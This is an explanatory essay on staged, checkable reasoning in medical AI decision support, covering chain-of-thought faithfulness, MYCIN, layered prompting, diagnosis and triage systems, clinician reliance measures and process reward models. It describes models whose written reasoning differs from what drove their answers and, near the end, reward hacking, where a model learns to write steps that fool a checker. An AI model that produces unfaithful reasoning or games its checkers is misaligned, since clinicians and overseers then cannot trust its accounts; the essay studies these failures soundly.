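# Staged, checkable reasoning in medical AI decision support, and what carries over to finance

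## What staged reasoning and transparency by design mean

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a particular patient, but the clinician still makes the decision. It can be as simple as a warning that two drugs on a prescription interact, or as ambitious as a program that proposes a diagnosis from a chest X-ray.

Many of the newer systems use language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. They compose an answer by repeating that prediction. Each prediction takes in all the text so far, including what the model has written, so it can help to have the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are usually called a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model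 asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes down Pythagoras' theorem, works out that the third side is 13 cm, and adds the sides to get 30 cm. In *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, Berger, Khanna and colleagues (2025) compare the technique to the way a clinician works through a difficult diagnosis. They count it as a gain in transparency, though whether it is one is a hard question.

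Staged reasoning goes further than a chain of thought by dividing the decision into parts, each with a recorded output that a person or another program can check before the next part begins. For a suspected pneumonia, the parts might be the findings on the X-ray, the diagnosis, the severity and the treatment. Checking each part is meant to catch a misread X-ray before it leads to a prescription. The idea is older than language models. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on antibiotics, chained together hand-written rules. *Layered Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Sanwal, 2025) presents a recent version.

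### A computation, an account of it, and a picture drawn afterwards

Suppose a 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a fever and a cough. A technician X-rays his chest on the department's own machine. Software takes both the image and the notes and outputs "pneumonia". It displays three sentences under the answer: "There is a hazy patch in the lower right lung. The patient has a fever and a cough. Together these suggest pneumonia." Beside them, it shows a copy of the X-ray with red shading over the lower right lung.

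Now suppose the answer depended mostly on the X-ray machine. The patient is invented, but Zech and colleagues found this fault in a real pneumonia detector. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* describes their study, in which the detector had learned to recognise the signature of an emergency-room device because pneumonia was much more common among patients imaged with that device. This worked on the data at hand but would fail at any hospital without the device.

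The record of the computation is the full list of numbers that the software calculated on its way from the image to the answer. The software can save this record, which includes the influence of the machine, and if the program is simple enough, a doctor could find that influence. For example, a score that adds one point each for age over 65, fast breathing and confusion has a record three lines long, and anyone can redo the sum. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* calls such rule-based models inherently explainable. A large neural network also produces a complete record, but practically nobody can read it, because the network spreads each calculation over many components that work at the same time, and several features can share the same set of numbers.

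The three sentences are the model's written reasoning, which it produces the same way it produces the answer, by predicting text. They may have helped produce the answer, since they come first and the model uses them as input for the text that follows. It's also possible that the image had already determined the answer and the sentences only supply the reasons a textbook would give. All three sentences could be true even though they don't mention the machine.

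The red cloud is a post hoc explanation. After the software produced its result, a separate procedure estimated which parts of the image had most affected that result. According to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, the most widely used explanation tools in medical AI are mainly of this kind, and heat maps do not always line up with the real pathology. A heat map might have exposed the fault here if the red had fallen on the edge of the film, well away from the lungs. But a heat map doesn't show why an area affected the result. If the machine affects the grain of the whole image, a red patch over the lung looks the same whether the software responded to the infection or to the grain.

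People, including researchers, often group all three under "explainability". Barez and colleagues sorted 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought by how much each relied on the written steps as an account of what the model had computed. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim depended on reading the steps this way. Among medical papers the figure was 14 of 35, or 40%, and in law and finance it was 3 of 13. These groups are small, and a language model did the first sorting from excerpts, though the researchers added manual checks in these fields. Still, 40% of medical papers is a lot if the written steps can differ from the computation, as they do in the case above.

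### Building the working so that people can inspect it

Transparency by design means building a system so that people can inspect how it works, instead of adding an explanation after it answers. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for the strictest version, in which high-stakes decisions use models that people can understand from the start. For language models, Barez and colleagues describe networks with most of their internal connections removed, which makes the remaining circuits easier to trace. But such a network would have to be far larger than an ordinary one to perform as well, which is currently impractical.

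Staging is a less demanding compromise. It leaves each component as opaque as before but shows what passes between them. How much this helps depends on how the components are connected. If the component that chooses a treatment receives only the recorded diagnosis and severity, the X-ray can affect the treatment only through those two entries, and a reader of the record knows what the choice was based on. If a single model has access to the X-ray throughout, the recorded diagnosis may have no effect on the treatment. Even when the components are strictly separated, the one that reads the X-ray can still be misled by the X-ray machine. It will then report "hazy patch, lower right lung", and someone will have to check the image.

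Intermediate verifiability means that a step's output can be compared with something outside the model, such as a record, a formula, a guideline or the clinician's own examination. A radiologist can look for a reported hazy patch on the scan, and a nurse can check a breathing rate against the chart. An entry that reads "overall picture concerning" can't be checked this way, even if it fits its stage. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* similarly says that doctors have less need to understand a network's inner steps when they can verify its output by eye, as with the traced outline of an organ, than when it gives them a diagnosis.

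The bioethicist Hazem Zohny draws a similar lesson from AMIE, Google's experimental system for clinical conversations, which sets out its reasoning step by step and cites clinical guidelines for its recommendations. In Zohny's *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, the citations come out as possibly deserving more weight than the thinking aloud, since a clinician can look them up and contest them. (He adds that guidelines are fallible and miss unusual patients, so agreement with one doesn't settle whether the advice is right.)

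### Plausible is not the same as faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which the displayed reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Plausibility is whether a reader finds the reasoning convincing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) notes that Jacovi and Goldberg formalised this difference in 2020. The three sentences about the man with the cough are very plausible but barely faithful.

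Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions. First, each step must be causally relevant. If changing "hazy patch" to "clear lungs" leaves the answer at "pneumonia", that step had no effect. Second, the conclusion must causally depend on the stated reasoning, not on an unstated factor such as the X-ray machine. Third, the account must be complete, which means disclosing every factor critical to the answer, but not every internal calculation. Fourth, the reasoning must be sound by the standards of its field. Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about this last condition, calling soundness "not a strict requirement" but then including it among conditions that are jointly necessary. Treating soundness as optional seems better for medicine, because clinicians need to see faithful accounts of unsound reasoning.

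A model's stated reasons can differ from the process that produced its answer. One cause is that a network follows many routes at once, while text can only describe one thing after another. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues on a model adding 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined something like a lookup table with a calculation, but when asked how it got the answer, it produced an explanation about carrying digits, the method children learn at school. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, since the text the model learned from explains addition that way.

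*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes such a demanding standard. It argues that an explanation in ordinary language compresses the underlying process, so one that omits an influence may be merely incomplete. That is a fair point about terminology, and an incomplete explanation may still predict the model's behaviour on most patients, but it is of little use when the omitted influence causes the errors. Barez and colleagues report, and partly accept, another defence: a textbook rationale for a correct diagnosis helps a doctor verify it, however the model reached it. They worry that the same rationale invites too much trust and can hide a systematic error.

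Both sides of that argument are easier to follow if we separate faithfulness from verifiability, which the literature doesn't always do. Sanwal, for instance, lists "faithfulness" as a benefit of checking each layer, but explains it as the chance to confirm or refute a step before the model builds on it, which is verifiability. A step can pass every check without having influenced the answer. False steps can also be easy to refute. If the software reports a hazy patch in the next patient from the same X-ray machine, and his lungs are clear, a radiologist who looks at the film will see that the patch isn't there, even without knowing anything about the machine. Verifiability can make up for a good deal of missing faithfulness, as long as someone checks the steps.

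### Measuring whether the clinician catches the error

Clinician oversight is a clinician's ability to accept correct advice and to detect and reject incorrect advice. It can fail through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without adequate checking, including when it is wrong. It can also fail through algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. Oversight has to be measured on both correct and incorrect advice, because a doctor could score perfectly on either one alone by always accepting or always rejecting what the machine recommends.

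Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, supply the pair now in common use. The person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. Without that first answer there is no telling whether someone who ended up agreeing with the AI was persuaded by it or had thought so all along. Adoption of correct advice, which they call relative AI reliance or RAIR, is

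$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the AI's correct answer}}{\text{cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

and resistance to incorrect advice, their relative self-reliance or RSR, is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept the correct answer}}{\text{cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

Each runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal for both.

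The table below uses invented numbers. Doctors judge 100 cases twice, once seeing only the AI's answer and once also seeing its written reasoning. To keep the arithmetic simple, their first answers are the same both times, and they never change an answer that matches the AI's.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Finally right, answer only | Finally right, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
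| Right | Right | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **All cases** | | **100** | **74** | **80** |

When the doctors see the reasoning, their accuracy rises from 74% to 80%, which is the accuracy of the AI alone. Their adoption of correct advice rises from 10/25 (40%) to 20/25 (80%). But their resistance to incorrect advice falls from 9/10 (90%) to 5/10 (50%), so they abandon a correct diagnosis five times instead of once.

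The reason is plain if one writes the accuracy as a sum:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{55 + 25\times\text{RAIR} + 10\times\text{RSR}}{100}$$

Adoption matters in 25 cases and resistance in only 10. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors for a doctor to catch, and average accuracy becomes a worse measure of whether anyone catches them. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that an aid can improve decisions solely by getting people to follow the AI more often.

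Experiments show that adoption and resistance can change separately. When Schemmer and colleagues had 200 lay participants judge whether hotel reviews were fake, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised adoption from 29.6% to 38.9%. Resistance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised adoption compared with explanations that only marked influential features, and lowered resistance compared with no explanation. This matches the pattern in the table, but the intervals were wide, with the drop in resistance anywhere from 1% to 24.6%.

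The measures have weaknesses. Schoeffer and colleagues object that in much real work nobody records an independent judgement before the AI's advice appears, and that people who have committed to a first answer may cling to it. The formulas also leave out every case where doctor and AI agree at the start. This matters for staged reasoning because a doctor who checks a stage might discover that both were wrong, and neither RAIR nor RSR would count that. There is also little medical evidence on these measures yet. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies across many fields and found that 20 had used novices; ten reported RAIR and nine RSR.

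### Three claims

The case for staged reasoning in medicine rests on three claims: that staging makes the AI more accurate, that it makes the AI's errors easier to find, and that clinicians then find them. Each claim needs different evidence. Researchers can test the first without clinicians, by running the same cases with and without stages and counting the correct answers. The second depends on whether a careful checker with enough time could use the record to locate the step that went wrong. Only the third depends on how busy clinicians use the software, and the main measure there is how often they resist incorrect advice. Greater accuracy could even lower that resistance, if doctors who seldom see the software fail stop checking it.

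## Dividing a clinical decision into stages

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify the organism causing an infection, it looked up the rules that could be used to identify one. If a rule depended on a fact the program didn't have, finding that fact became a smaller goal with its own rules. If no rule could supply the fact, the program prompted the doctor to type it in. MYCIN grew to include about 450 rules, which its builders had drawn from medical experts, and a list of 120 organisms.

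*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation. After 14 questions, MYCIN has recorded that the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. Question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints rule 37. Under that rule, the three recorded facts plus an infection from outside the hospital are strong evidence, 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1, for a family of bacteria called Enterobacteriaceae. After a second WHY, MYCIN prints rule 3, which uses the family to identify the organism. The command HOW shows where a recorded fact came from. For the oxygen entry, MYCIN prints rule 27, which it had used to infer that entry. For the staining result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the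 question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN could explain its reasoning because it kept a tree of its goals as it worked. For each goal, the tree recorded the rules MYCIN had tried, whether each rule had succeeded, and which condition had failed if it hadn't. MYCIN printed its explanations from this tree, so the rule on the screen was the one that had produced the conclusion, and the explanation could not differ from the computation.

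That didn't make the rules convincing. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN's rules condense models of disease that the program doesn't contain. If A leads to A1, A1 leads to A2, and A2 points to B, the experts would write "if A then B" and leave out the middle. This works well for diagnosis, but a doctor who asks why A points to B just gets the same rule again. The printout also couldn't protect anyone from a false entry. The computer scientist John McCarthy once entered amniotic fluid as the source of a male patient's sample, and MYCIN accepted it.

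Outside experts disagreed with MYCIN's recommendations no more often than with those of Stanford's own infectious disease specialists. But its builders stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978 without trying it on a hospital ward. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book on the project, attributes this mostly to practical problems. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of which another computer in the same building could have answered, and doctors couldn't enter a key fact until the program asked for it. The machines were expensive, and the program covered only a few kinds of infection. The builders had surveyed physicians and concluded that doctors wouldn't accept a program that couldn't explain itself. They may have been right, but MYCIN's ability to explain itself wasn't enough to get it into use.

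### Layered chain of thought

A language model can read the patient's notes, which gets rid of most of the typing, but it has no tree of rules to print. In January 2025 Sanwal, an engineer at News Corporation, proposed layered chain of thought as a way to make a model's written reasoning checkable as it goes along. The method has five steps:

1. **Sub-problem.** The model or the user breaks the question into smaller ones, one per layer.
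2. **Partial reasoning.** The model reasons about one of them only.
3. **Verification.** A database, another program or a person tests the partial conclusion.
4. **Refinement.** The model corrects whatever the test found wrong or missing.
5. **Progression.** The model goes on to the next layer.

In the medical example, a person who has had a fever, a sore throat and fatigue for eight days asks whether to see a doctor. A system using an ordinary chain of thought attributes the symptoms to a virus and recommends rest, with a visit if they last beyond ten days. In the layered version, the system first lists the symptoms and identifies age and local infection rates as relevant. It then checks a local health database and finds many cases of strep throat in the area. In the second layer, it considers possible strep and which groups face more danger from it, then checks whether the user belongs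 to one of them. It finally advises booking a visit, especially for anyone at higher risk.

This advice is better, but it's hard to attribute the improvement to the layers. The database supplied new information, the local strep figures, rather than testing the model's conclusions. If the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt had included those figures, the model might have recommended the same visit. A fair comparison would give both versions the same information and vary only the checking.

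The rest of the evidence is thin. Sanwal gives two more worked examples, about an investment and a software team, and a table that rates the layered method higher on qualities such as factual consistency. A chart, "tested over 1000 tasks", shows the layered method making fewer errors at a given quality of explanation. Sanwal doesn't describe the tasks, name the models, or explain how anyone scored errors or quality, so nobody could repeat the test, and it deserves very little weight. The paper leaves user studies to future work. Berger and colleagues recommend the method for triage in their survey, saying it offers "intermediate verifiability", but they don't test it themselves.

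### Splitting by task, role, source and outcome

An older method has better evidence behind it. In *CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, DiagnosisGPT, to lay out its work in five parts. The model summarises the patient's symptoms. A search component then shortlists diseases from a database of 9,604. The model compares each shortlisted disease with the symptoms, then gives each a confidence, with all the confidences adding up to 1. If the highest confidence is above a set threshold, the model gives that diagnosis; otherwise, it asks the patient about another symptom.

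The confidences also help to choose the question. Chen and colleagues measure how undecided the model is by the entropy of its confidences,

$$H = -\sum_{d} c_d \log c_d$$

where $c_d$ is the confidence in disease $d$. Confidences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 give an entropy of 1.51 bits, and 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 give 0.88. The training examples favour the question that lowers the entropy most. (As written, the formula assumes that the patient will say yes, which flatters questions about telling but rare symptoms.)

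Chen and colleagues tested the model on 1,148 real cases, with GPT-4 playing the patient and answering only yes or no. For each case the model had to choose among three diseases, one of them correct. It was right 56.9% of the time without asking questions and 64.5% of the time when it could ask them, at an average of 3.1 questions. GPT-4 scored 62.5% and Claude 3 Opus 62.1%, though both models are now long out of date. Chen and colleagues also ran a more useful comparison, in which they retrained the model on the same material but let it decide without the confidence step. Accuracy fell from 62.4% to 59.2%, and the average number of questions fell from 1.8 to 0.8. The extra stage therefore added about three percentage points of accuracy, perhaps mostly because it stopped the model from answering too soon.

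When the model had to draw up its own shortlist from all 9,604 diseases, its best accuracy was 44.2%. Part of that drop is due to the harder task, but the shortlist also limits the later stages, since the model can't diagnose a disease that isn't on it. And because the confidences must add up to 1, a shortlist of wrong diseases still gets all of the confidence, so the record looks just like that of a sound diagnosis.

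*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which language models play a panel of physicians with different roles. The system starts with limited information about a patient, as a doctor would, and has to ask questions and order tests before committing to a diagnosis. Between rounds it estimates the cost of the next step, and it also combines several model responses. Microsoft reports four times the accuracy of experienced physicians, at lower cost. That ratio implies that the physicians were right in at most a quarter of cases, so these can't have been ordinary patients under ordinary conditions. The result is also for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the division into roles contributed, as opposed to the cost estimates or the combining of responses.

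Diagnosing a rare disease can be divided by source of evidence, because the clue may be in the notes, the genome or an obscure case report. DeepRare, which Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, accepts a free-text description, a list of standardised terms for the patient's abnormalities, or a file of genetic variants. According to *AI agents in clinical practice*, the system extracts the patient's features, ranks the variants, reviews guidelines and analyses genomic databases. It produces a ranked list drawn from 3,134 diseases, with references for its reasoning.

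Ten rare-disease specialists checked DeepRare's references in 180 cases, with three specialists reviewing each case. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which presents a different system for rare diseases, reports that the references were 95.4% accurate. That accuracy helps clinicians who want to look things up, but a sound reference can appear under a wrong diagnosis. The system in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* has the narrower task of comparing two named diseases and tracing the evidence for each feature relevant to choosing between them. The ranking of diseases also calls for some caution. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) found that language models still do worse than the older software for diagnosing rare diseases. DeepRare adds databases and genetic analysis to a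 language model, so this result may not apply to it, but any claim for such a system needs a comparison with the older tools.

*TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) divides the reasoning by outcome. The aim was for a model to estimate a hospital patient's risk of death from their measurements, so that staff could rank patients by urgency. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning ruined the ranking. When one model, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned before answering, it assigned at least 99.98% probability to one outcome for each of 3,228 patients. In 71.7% of cases, its reasoning ended in a verdict like "this patient is likely to die", which determined the answer that followed. The reasoning also tended to collect evidence for only one outcome.

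TRIAGE, the system they built, writes out the evidence that the patient will survive and, separately, the evidence that the patient will die. No summary or verdict may follow. The next thing the model produces is a single token for the outcome, and the system reads the risk from the probabilities the model gives to the two possible tokens. If the model's raw scores for them are $\ell_{\text{death}}$ and $\ell_{\text{survival}}$, then

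$$\text{risk of death} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{death}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{death}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{survival}}}}$$

Jang and colleagues taught a small model this format by having a larger model assume each outcome in turn and list only the measurements that supported that outcome. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, to improve the risk scores.

On one dataset, before the reinforcement learning, the two-sided version scored 56.4 out of 100 on a measure of how well it identified the patients who died. A version trained to give only the answer scored 53.4, and a version trained on one-sided reasoning scored 43.1. The three-point difference between the two-sided and answer-only versions could be due to variation between runs. The one-sided version scored about ten points below the answer-only version, a much larger difference, so adding a written stage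 can make predictions worse.

Across five datasets, four on death and one on sepsis, the finished system scored 57.4, against 55.5 for the best specialised model that gives no explanation in words. Its stated risks were also much closer to the rates at which patients died or developed sepsis, with an average gap of 0.038, against 0.219 for the best earlier method based on a language model. Some of this improvement came from the reinforcement learning rather than the two-sided format, since the gap was still 0.180 before that training. Clinicians found the two-sided reasoning more helpful than the one-sided kind, though no more correct. Jang and colleagues call the system a research prototype and haven't validated it for clinical use.

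### A missed clot

The Wells score helps doctors decide how to look for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs. It gives 1.5 points each for a heart rate above 100, recent surgery and a previous clot, and points for several other items. A patient who scores above 4 goes for CT angiography, a scan that shows those arteries. A patient who scores 4 or below first has a D-dimer blood test, which detects fragments that clots leave as they break down.

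Take an invented patient, a 58-year-old woman who is short of breath 12 days after a hip operation. Her heart rate is 112. A letter from 2019, deep in her file, mentions a clot in her leg. None of the other items apply. (One of them gives 3 points if the doctor thinks an embolism at least as likely as any other diagnosis, but her X-ray makes pneumonia look likelier.) Software that stages the decision might produce either of these records:

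| Stage | Letter found | Letter missed |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Heart rate 112; surgery 12 days ago; previous clot, 2019 | Heart rate 112; surgery 12 days ago; no previous clot |
| Score | 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 3.0 |
| Against the cut-off | Above 4 | Not above 4 |
| Next test | CT angiography | D-dimer |

In the right-hand column, the last three rows are all correct given the first. Anyone who redoes the sum will get 3.0, and the rule prescribes a D-dimer test for that score. The mistake is the finding "no previous clot", which a reader can catch only by checking the old letter or asking the woman.

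If the software lists only what it found, the entry reads "heart rate 112; surgery 12 days ago", and the doctor has to notice that previous clots aren't mentioned. If it adds "no previous clot", someone can at least contradict that statement. "No previous clot in this year's notes; older letters not searched" would be better still, because the doctor would know where to look.

The harm depends on the result of the D-dimer blood test. Surgery alone often raises D-dimer, and if the result were raised, she would still have the scan, but later. If it were normal, the doctor might rule out an embolism without a scan, using a shortcut meant for patients at lower risk.

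An early mistake can also leave the decision unchanged. If the doctor had thought an embolism was the most likely diagnosis, the extra 3 points would have raised the two scores to 7.5 and 6.0, and the patient would have had the scan in both cases. A hospital that reviewed only the final decisions would never learn that its software was skipping old letters.

### Where to make the cuts

Mistakes like this are harder to find when there are fewer stages. If the software had shown only "Wells score 3.0, order D-dimer", the doctor would have had to rebuild the score from the notes to find what was missing. But every extra stage is another chance to go wrong. If each stage is right 95% of the time and nobody checks, a four-stage chain is entirely right 81% of the time, and a ten-stage chain only 60%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that smaller stages are no easier to get right,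 and neither is quite true. Extra stages also give the doctor more to read, and Sanwal concedes that each layer adds at least one more exchange with the model, which takes time and money.

Stages also lose information. The Wells score gives the same 1.5 points to heart rates of 101 and 160. MYCIN stopped pursuing a rule if the evidence for one of its conditions was 0.2 or less, which spared doctors some pointless questions. But this also meant that two rules that each gave 0.1 in favour of streptococcus were not enough to put it on the list of suspected organisms. Such thresholds are convenient between stages, but they can discard several weak signs of the same disease.

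Splitting a decision by clinical task, such as findings, score and test, follows the way doctors already write up a case, so a reader knows what belongs in each entry. Its weakness is that each stage relies on the one before, as the missed letter shows. Splitting by source of evidence is less vulnerable to early errors. MYCIN's builders found that the best protection against bad data was to have several sources bear on the same conclusion. For example, fever and a high white cell count both indicate how severe an infection is, so one wrong reading does less damage.

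Sources can overlap. If the notes and an old scan report both mention the same clot, a final stage that doesn't check for overlap may count it twice, and nothing in MYCIN prevented this. Some findings also mean little on their own. Breathlessness has many causes and a clear chest X-ray is usually reassuring, but severe breathlessness with a clear X-ray is a reason to consider an embolism. If one component processes the notes and another processes the X-ray, neither has both findings, so the real decision is made in the stage that combines their outputs.

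The choice between one model and several involves a similar trade-off. A component given only the list of findings has to base the Wells score on that list, but it can't take the 2019 letter into account. A single model that reads the whole file at every stage might use the letter to correct the findings, or it might use the letter without reporting it and leave the findings wrong. Using several models to get a second opinion only helps if they make different mistakes. Copies of one model in different roles share the same training, so they may well all give the same wrong answer.

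None of these choices helps if the first framing is wrong. In the example, somebody had already decided to ask whether to look for a clot. If the woman's breathlessness came from a failing heart, the software could find every letter, add every point correctly and still send her for the wrong test. Sanwal's method has the same gap, because it verifies the answer to each sub-problem but not the division into sub-problems. In the sore-throat example, once the first layer has identified strep, the second is about who is at risk from strep. Eight days of fever, sore throat and fatigue also fit glandular fever, but no later check would raise that possibility.

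MYCIN's builders also found that they could fix a wrong rule fairly easily, but that a wrong conceptual scheme was much harder to correct. They admit they were always tempted to add more rules before reconsidering the whole approach. A partial remedy is to record the framing as a separate stage, along with the alternatives not assessed: "Question: pulmonary embolism? Not assessed: heart failure, heart attack." A doctor who has just listened to the woman's chest can disagree with that line before reading further.

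## Checking each stage before the next begins

In Sanwal's layered method, a database, another program or a person tests each partial conclusion, but the method includes little guidance on which to use, although each catches different mistakes. A rule can redo a sum, a comparison with the patient's record can expose an invented symptom, and a second model can assess free text that no rule covers. A person is needed when the check requires going back to ask the patient.

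A system for choosing emergency scans illustrates the differences. The American College of Radiology publishes criteria for which scan suits which patient, sorted as of June 2024 into 224 topics such as "Suspected Pulmonary Embolism". Few doctors turn to these criteria first, perhaps because the text is dense and emergency departments are busy. In *Evidence Is All You Need*, Yao, Chae and colleagues (2024) split the decision into two steps. A language model reads a one-sentence description of the patient and picks a topic, then an ordinary program looks up the scan that the criteria recommend for that topic.

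### Formulas and rules

The lookup gives the same scan for the same topic every time, whereas a language model might not. *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment* (Yao, Chae and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, compares the two-part system with asking the model directly which scan to order. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, the two-part system was at least 40% more accurate on each of five sets of cases.

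But the lookup only guarantees that the scan follows from the topic, and the model can get the topic wrong. The 2024 preprint by Yao and colleagues gives examples:

| Patient | Topic the model chose | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Man with hoarseness and breathlessness | Hearing loss and/or vertigo | He had neither |
| Woman with new hair along her jawline | Hirsutism | No such topic exists |
| Boy of 4 with a cough | Acute respiratory illness | The topic is for adults |
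| Dialysis patient with severe abdominal pain and cloudy dialysis fluid | Abdominal pain | Sepsis was the better topic |

Simple rules would catch two of these, because "hirsutism" isn't on the list and a four-year-old isn't an adult. A comparison with the description would catch the hearing loss. The mistake about the dialysis patient is harder to catch because she did have abdominal pain and the topic exists. That check needs a person or system that can recognize what cloudy fluid can mean.

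A rule can also be too coarse. The criteria divide suspected pulmonary embolism into four variants, and they recommend no scan for a patient at low or intermediate risk with a negative D-dimer test. The system keeps only one variant per topic. Yao and colleagues kept the high-risk one, reasoning that an emergency patient who fits the topic is probably at high risk. The system would therefore recommend a scan for a low-risk patient with a negative test, and checking the lookup would not catch the error, because the lookup itself would have worked correctly.

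Sometimes a wrong topic still leads to the right scan. For example, "Major Blunt Trauma" and "Penetrating Torso Trauma" call for the same X-rays. This probably explains why asking Claude to reason step by step improved its choice of topic by up to 17% but made no significant difference to its choice of scan. Confusing the two topics would start to matter if the College revised its criteria to give them different scans.

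Yao and colleagues also ran a small trial. They asked 23 medical students and seven resident physicians to order scans from a menu of 1,150 for 50 simulated patients, at about one patient a minute. The participants saw the system's recommendation for a random half of the patients. Their accuracy was 15.8% without it and 25.0% with it, and the rates of unnecessary and missed scans didn't change significantly.

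An accuracy of 25.0% is still low. The same model scored 58.0% on a different set of 117 real cases, so participants may have ignored much correct advice. Accuracy here means agreement with the criteria, which residents at a large teaching hospital may not have learned to follow. The averages combine good and bad recommendations, so they don't show how often participants rejected a bad one. The trial is now mostly of historical interest because the model dates from June 2024.

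Rules work best where a profession has already written down its judgement as a series of explicit decisions. One example is assessing risk of bias, or whether a clinical trial's design could have distorted its results. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, trained a model on this task using fixed rules that checked each step. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its flagged cases that are correct, was 6.5% higher than with rules that checked only the final answer. Most clinical reasoning has not been written down as explicit steps like these.

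### The record and the cited source

Comparing each step with the patient's record can catch made-up facts. In one test case, a chain of reasoning includes an invented result for AFP, a substance in the blood that some tumours produce. The result appears at steps 5, 8 and 9, but the chain still reaches the correct diagnosis. Checking only the diagnosis would therefore miss the error, which a program could catch by searching the record for an AFP result and finding none.

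This kind of check is much worse at catching omissions, such as leaving out the old letter about the clot, and it can't show whether the notes are right.

General medical claims have to be checked against a published source. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduces SourceCheckup, which automates this check. SourceCheckup generates medical questions and collects a model's answers with their citations. It then splits each answer into separate statements, downloads the cited pages and tests the statements against them. A statement counts as supported if at least one source in the same answer supports it, and an answer counts as fully supported only if all of its statements are.

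The second measure is much stricter. If a model supported 95.4% of its statements (the figure for DeepRare's references) and each answer contained ten independent statements, only 62% of answers would be fully supported.

SourceCheckup agreed with a consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to identify a model that cites badly, but when few statements are unsupported, SourceCheckup's mistakes could outnumber them.

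Even a supported statement may not apply to the patient, as when a guideline for adults supports a dose that would harm a child. The source can also be out of date. Or the model may have reached its answer first and found the source afterwards. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose to prevent this by allowing the model to reason only from sources it has already retrieved. Their library would record the version of each guideline and the strength of its evidence, and a log would keep every step for later review. They haven't built a prototype. I would be surprised if the restriction held completely, since what a language model learned in training still affects its answers.

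### A second model

Many steps have neither a formula nor a line in the record to settle them. For these, developers have turned to process reward models, which are models trained to score each step of another model's reasoning. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, give each step a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. The score for the whole chain is that of its weakest step:

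$$r_{\text{chain}} = \min(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_K)$$

Scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.92 therefore give the chain 0.30, however good the other steps are.

Getting examples of good and bad steps to train on is the hard part. Having physicians label steps is expensive, so earlier developers had a model continue from each step several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. This method gives low scores to sound early steps in difficult cases, where the model goes wrong later. Yun and colleagues instead gave a large model the question, the correct answer and relevant medical documents, and had it label each step. They then trained a much smaller model on this data, which cost less than $20 to produce.

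When the system is in use, the small model no longer sees the correct answer, but it also sees retrieved documents. The system searches for those documents using the question and one of the chains, picked at random. If that chain is about the wrong disease, the documents may be too.

The system generates up to 64 chains for each question and uses the scores to choose among their answers. This improved the underlying models by up to 13.50% and raised a small model's score to 80.35% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. But OpenAI's o4-mini scored 93.95% on the same test without the checker, so a stronger model can outperform a weaker one that uses it. The method also selects among finished chains, whereas staged reasoning needs a checker that can stop a bad step before the next one begins.

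Developers can also use step scores in training. In *FaithMed* (2026), a very small model that was rewarded for each step during reinforcement learning reached an overall accuracy of 47.8%, compared with 41.0% for one trained without those rewards. When the model had first learned from worked examples, the gain was only about one point, from 46.0% to 47.1%. A model trained this way can learn to write steps that score well with the checker without being correct, a risk that Pronesti and colleagues call reward hacking. The same checker would then be a poor safeguard once the model was in use.

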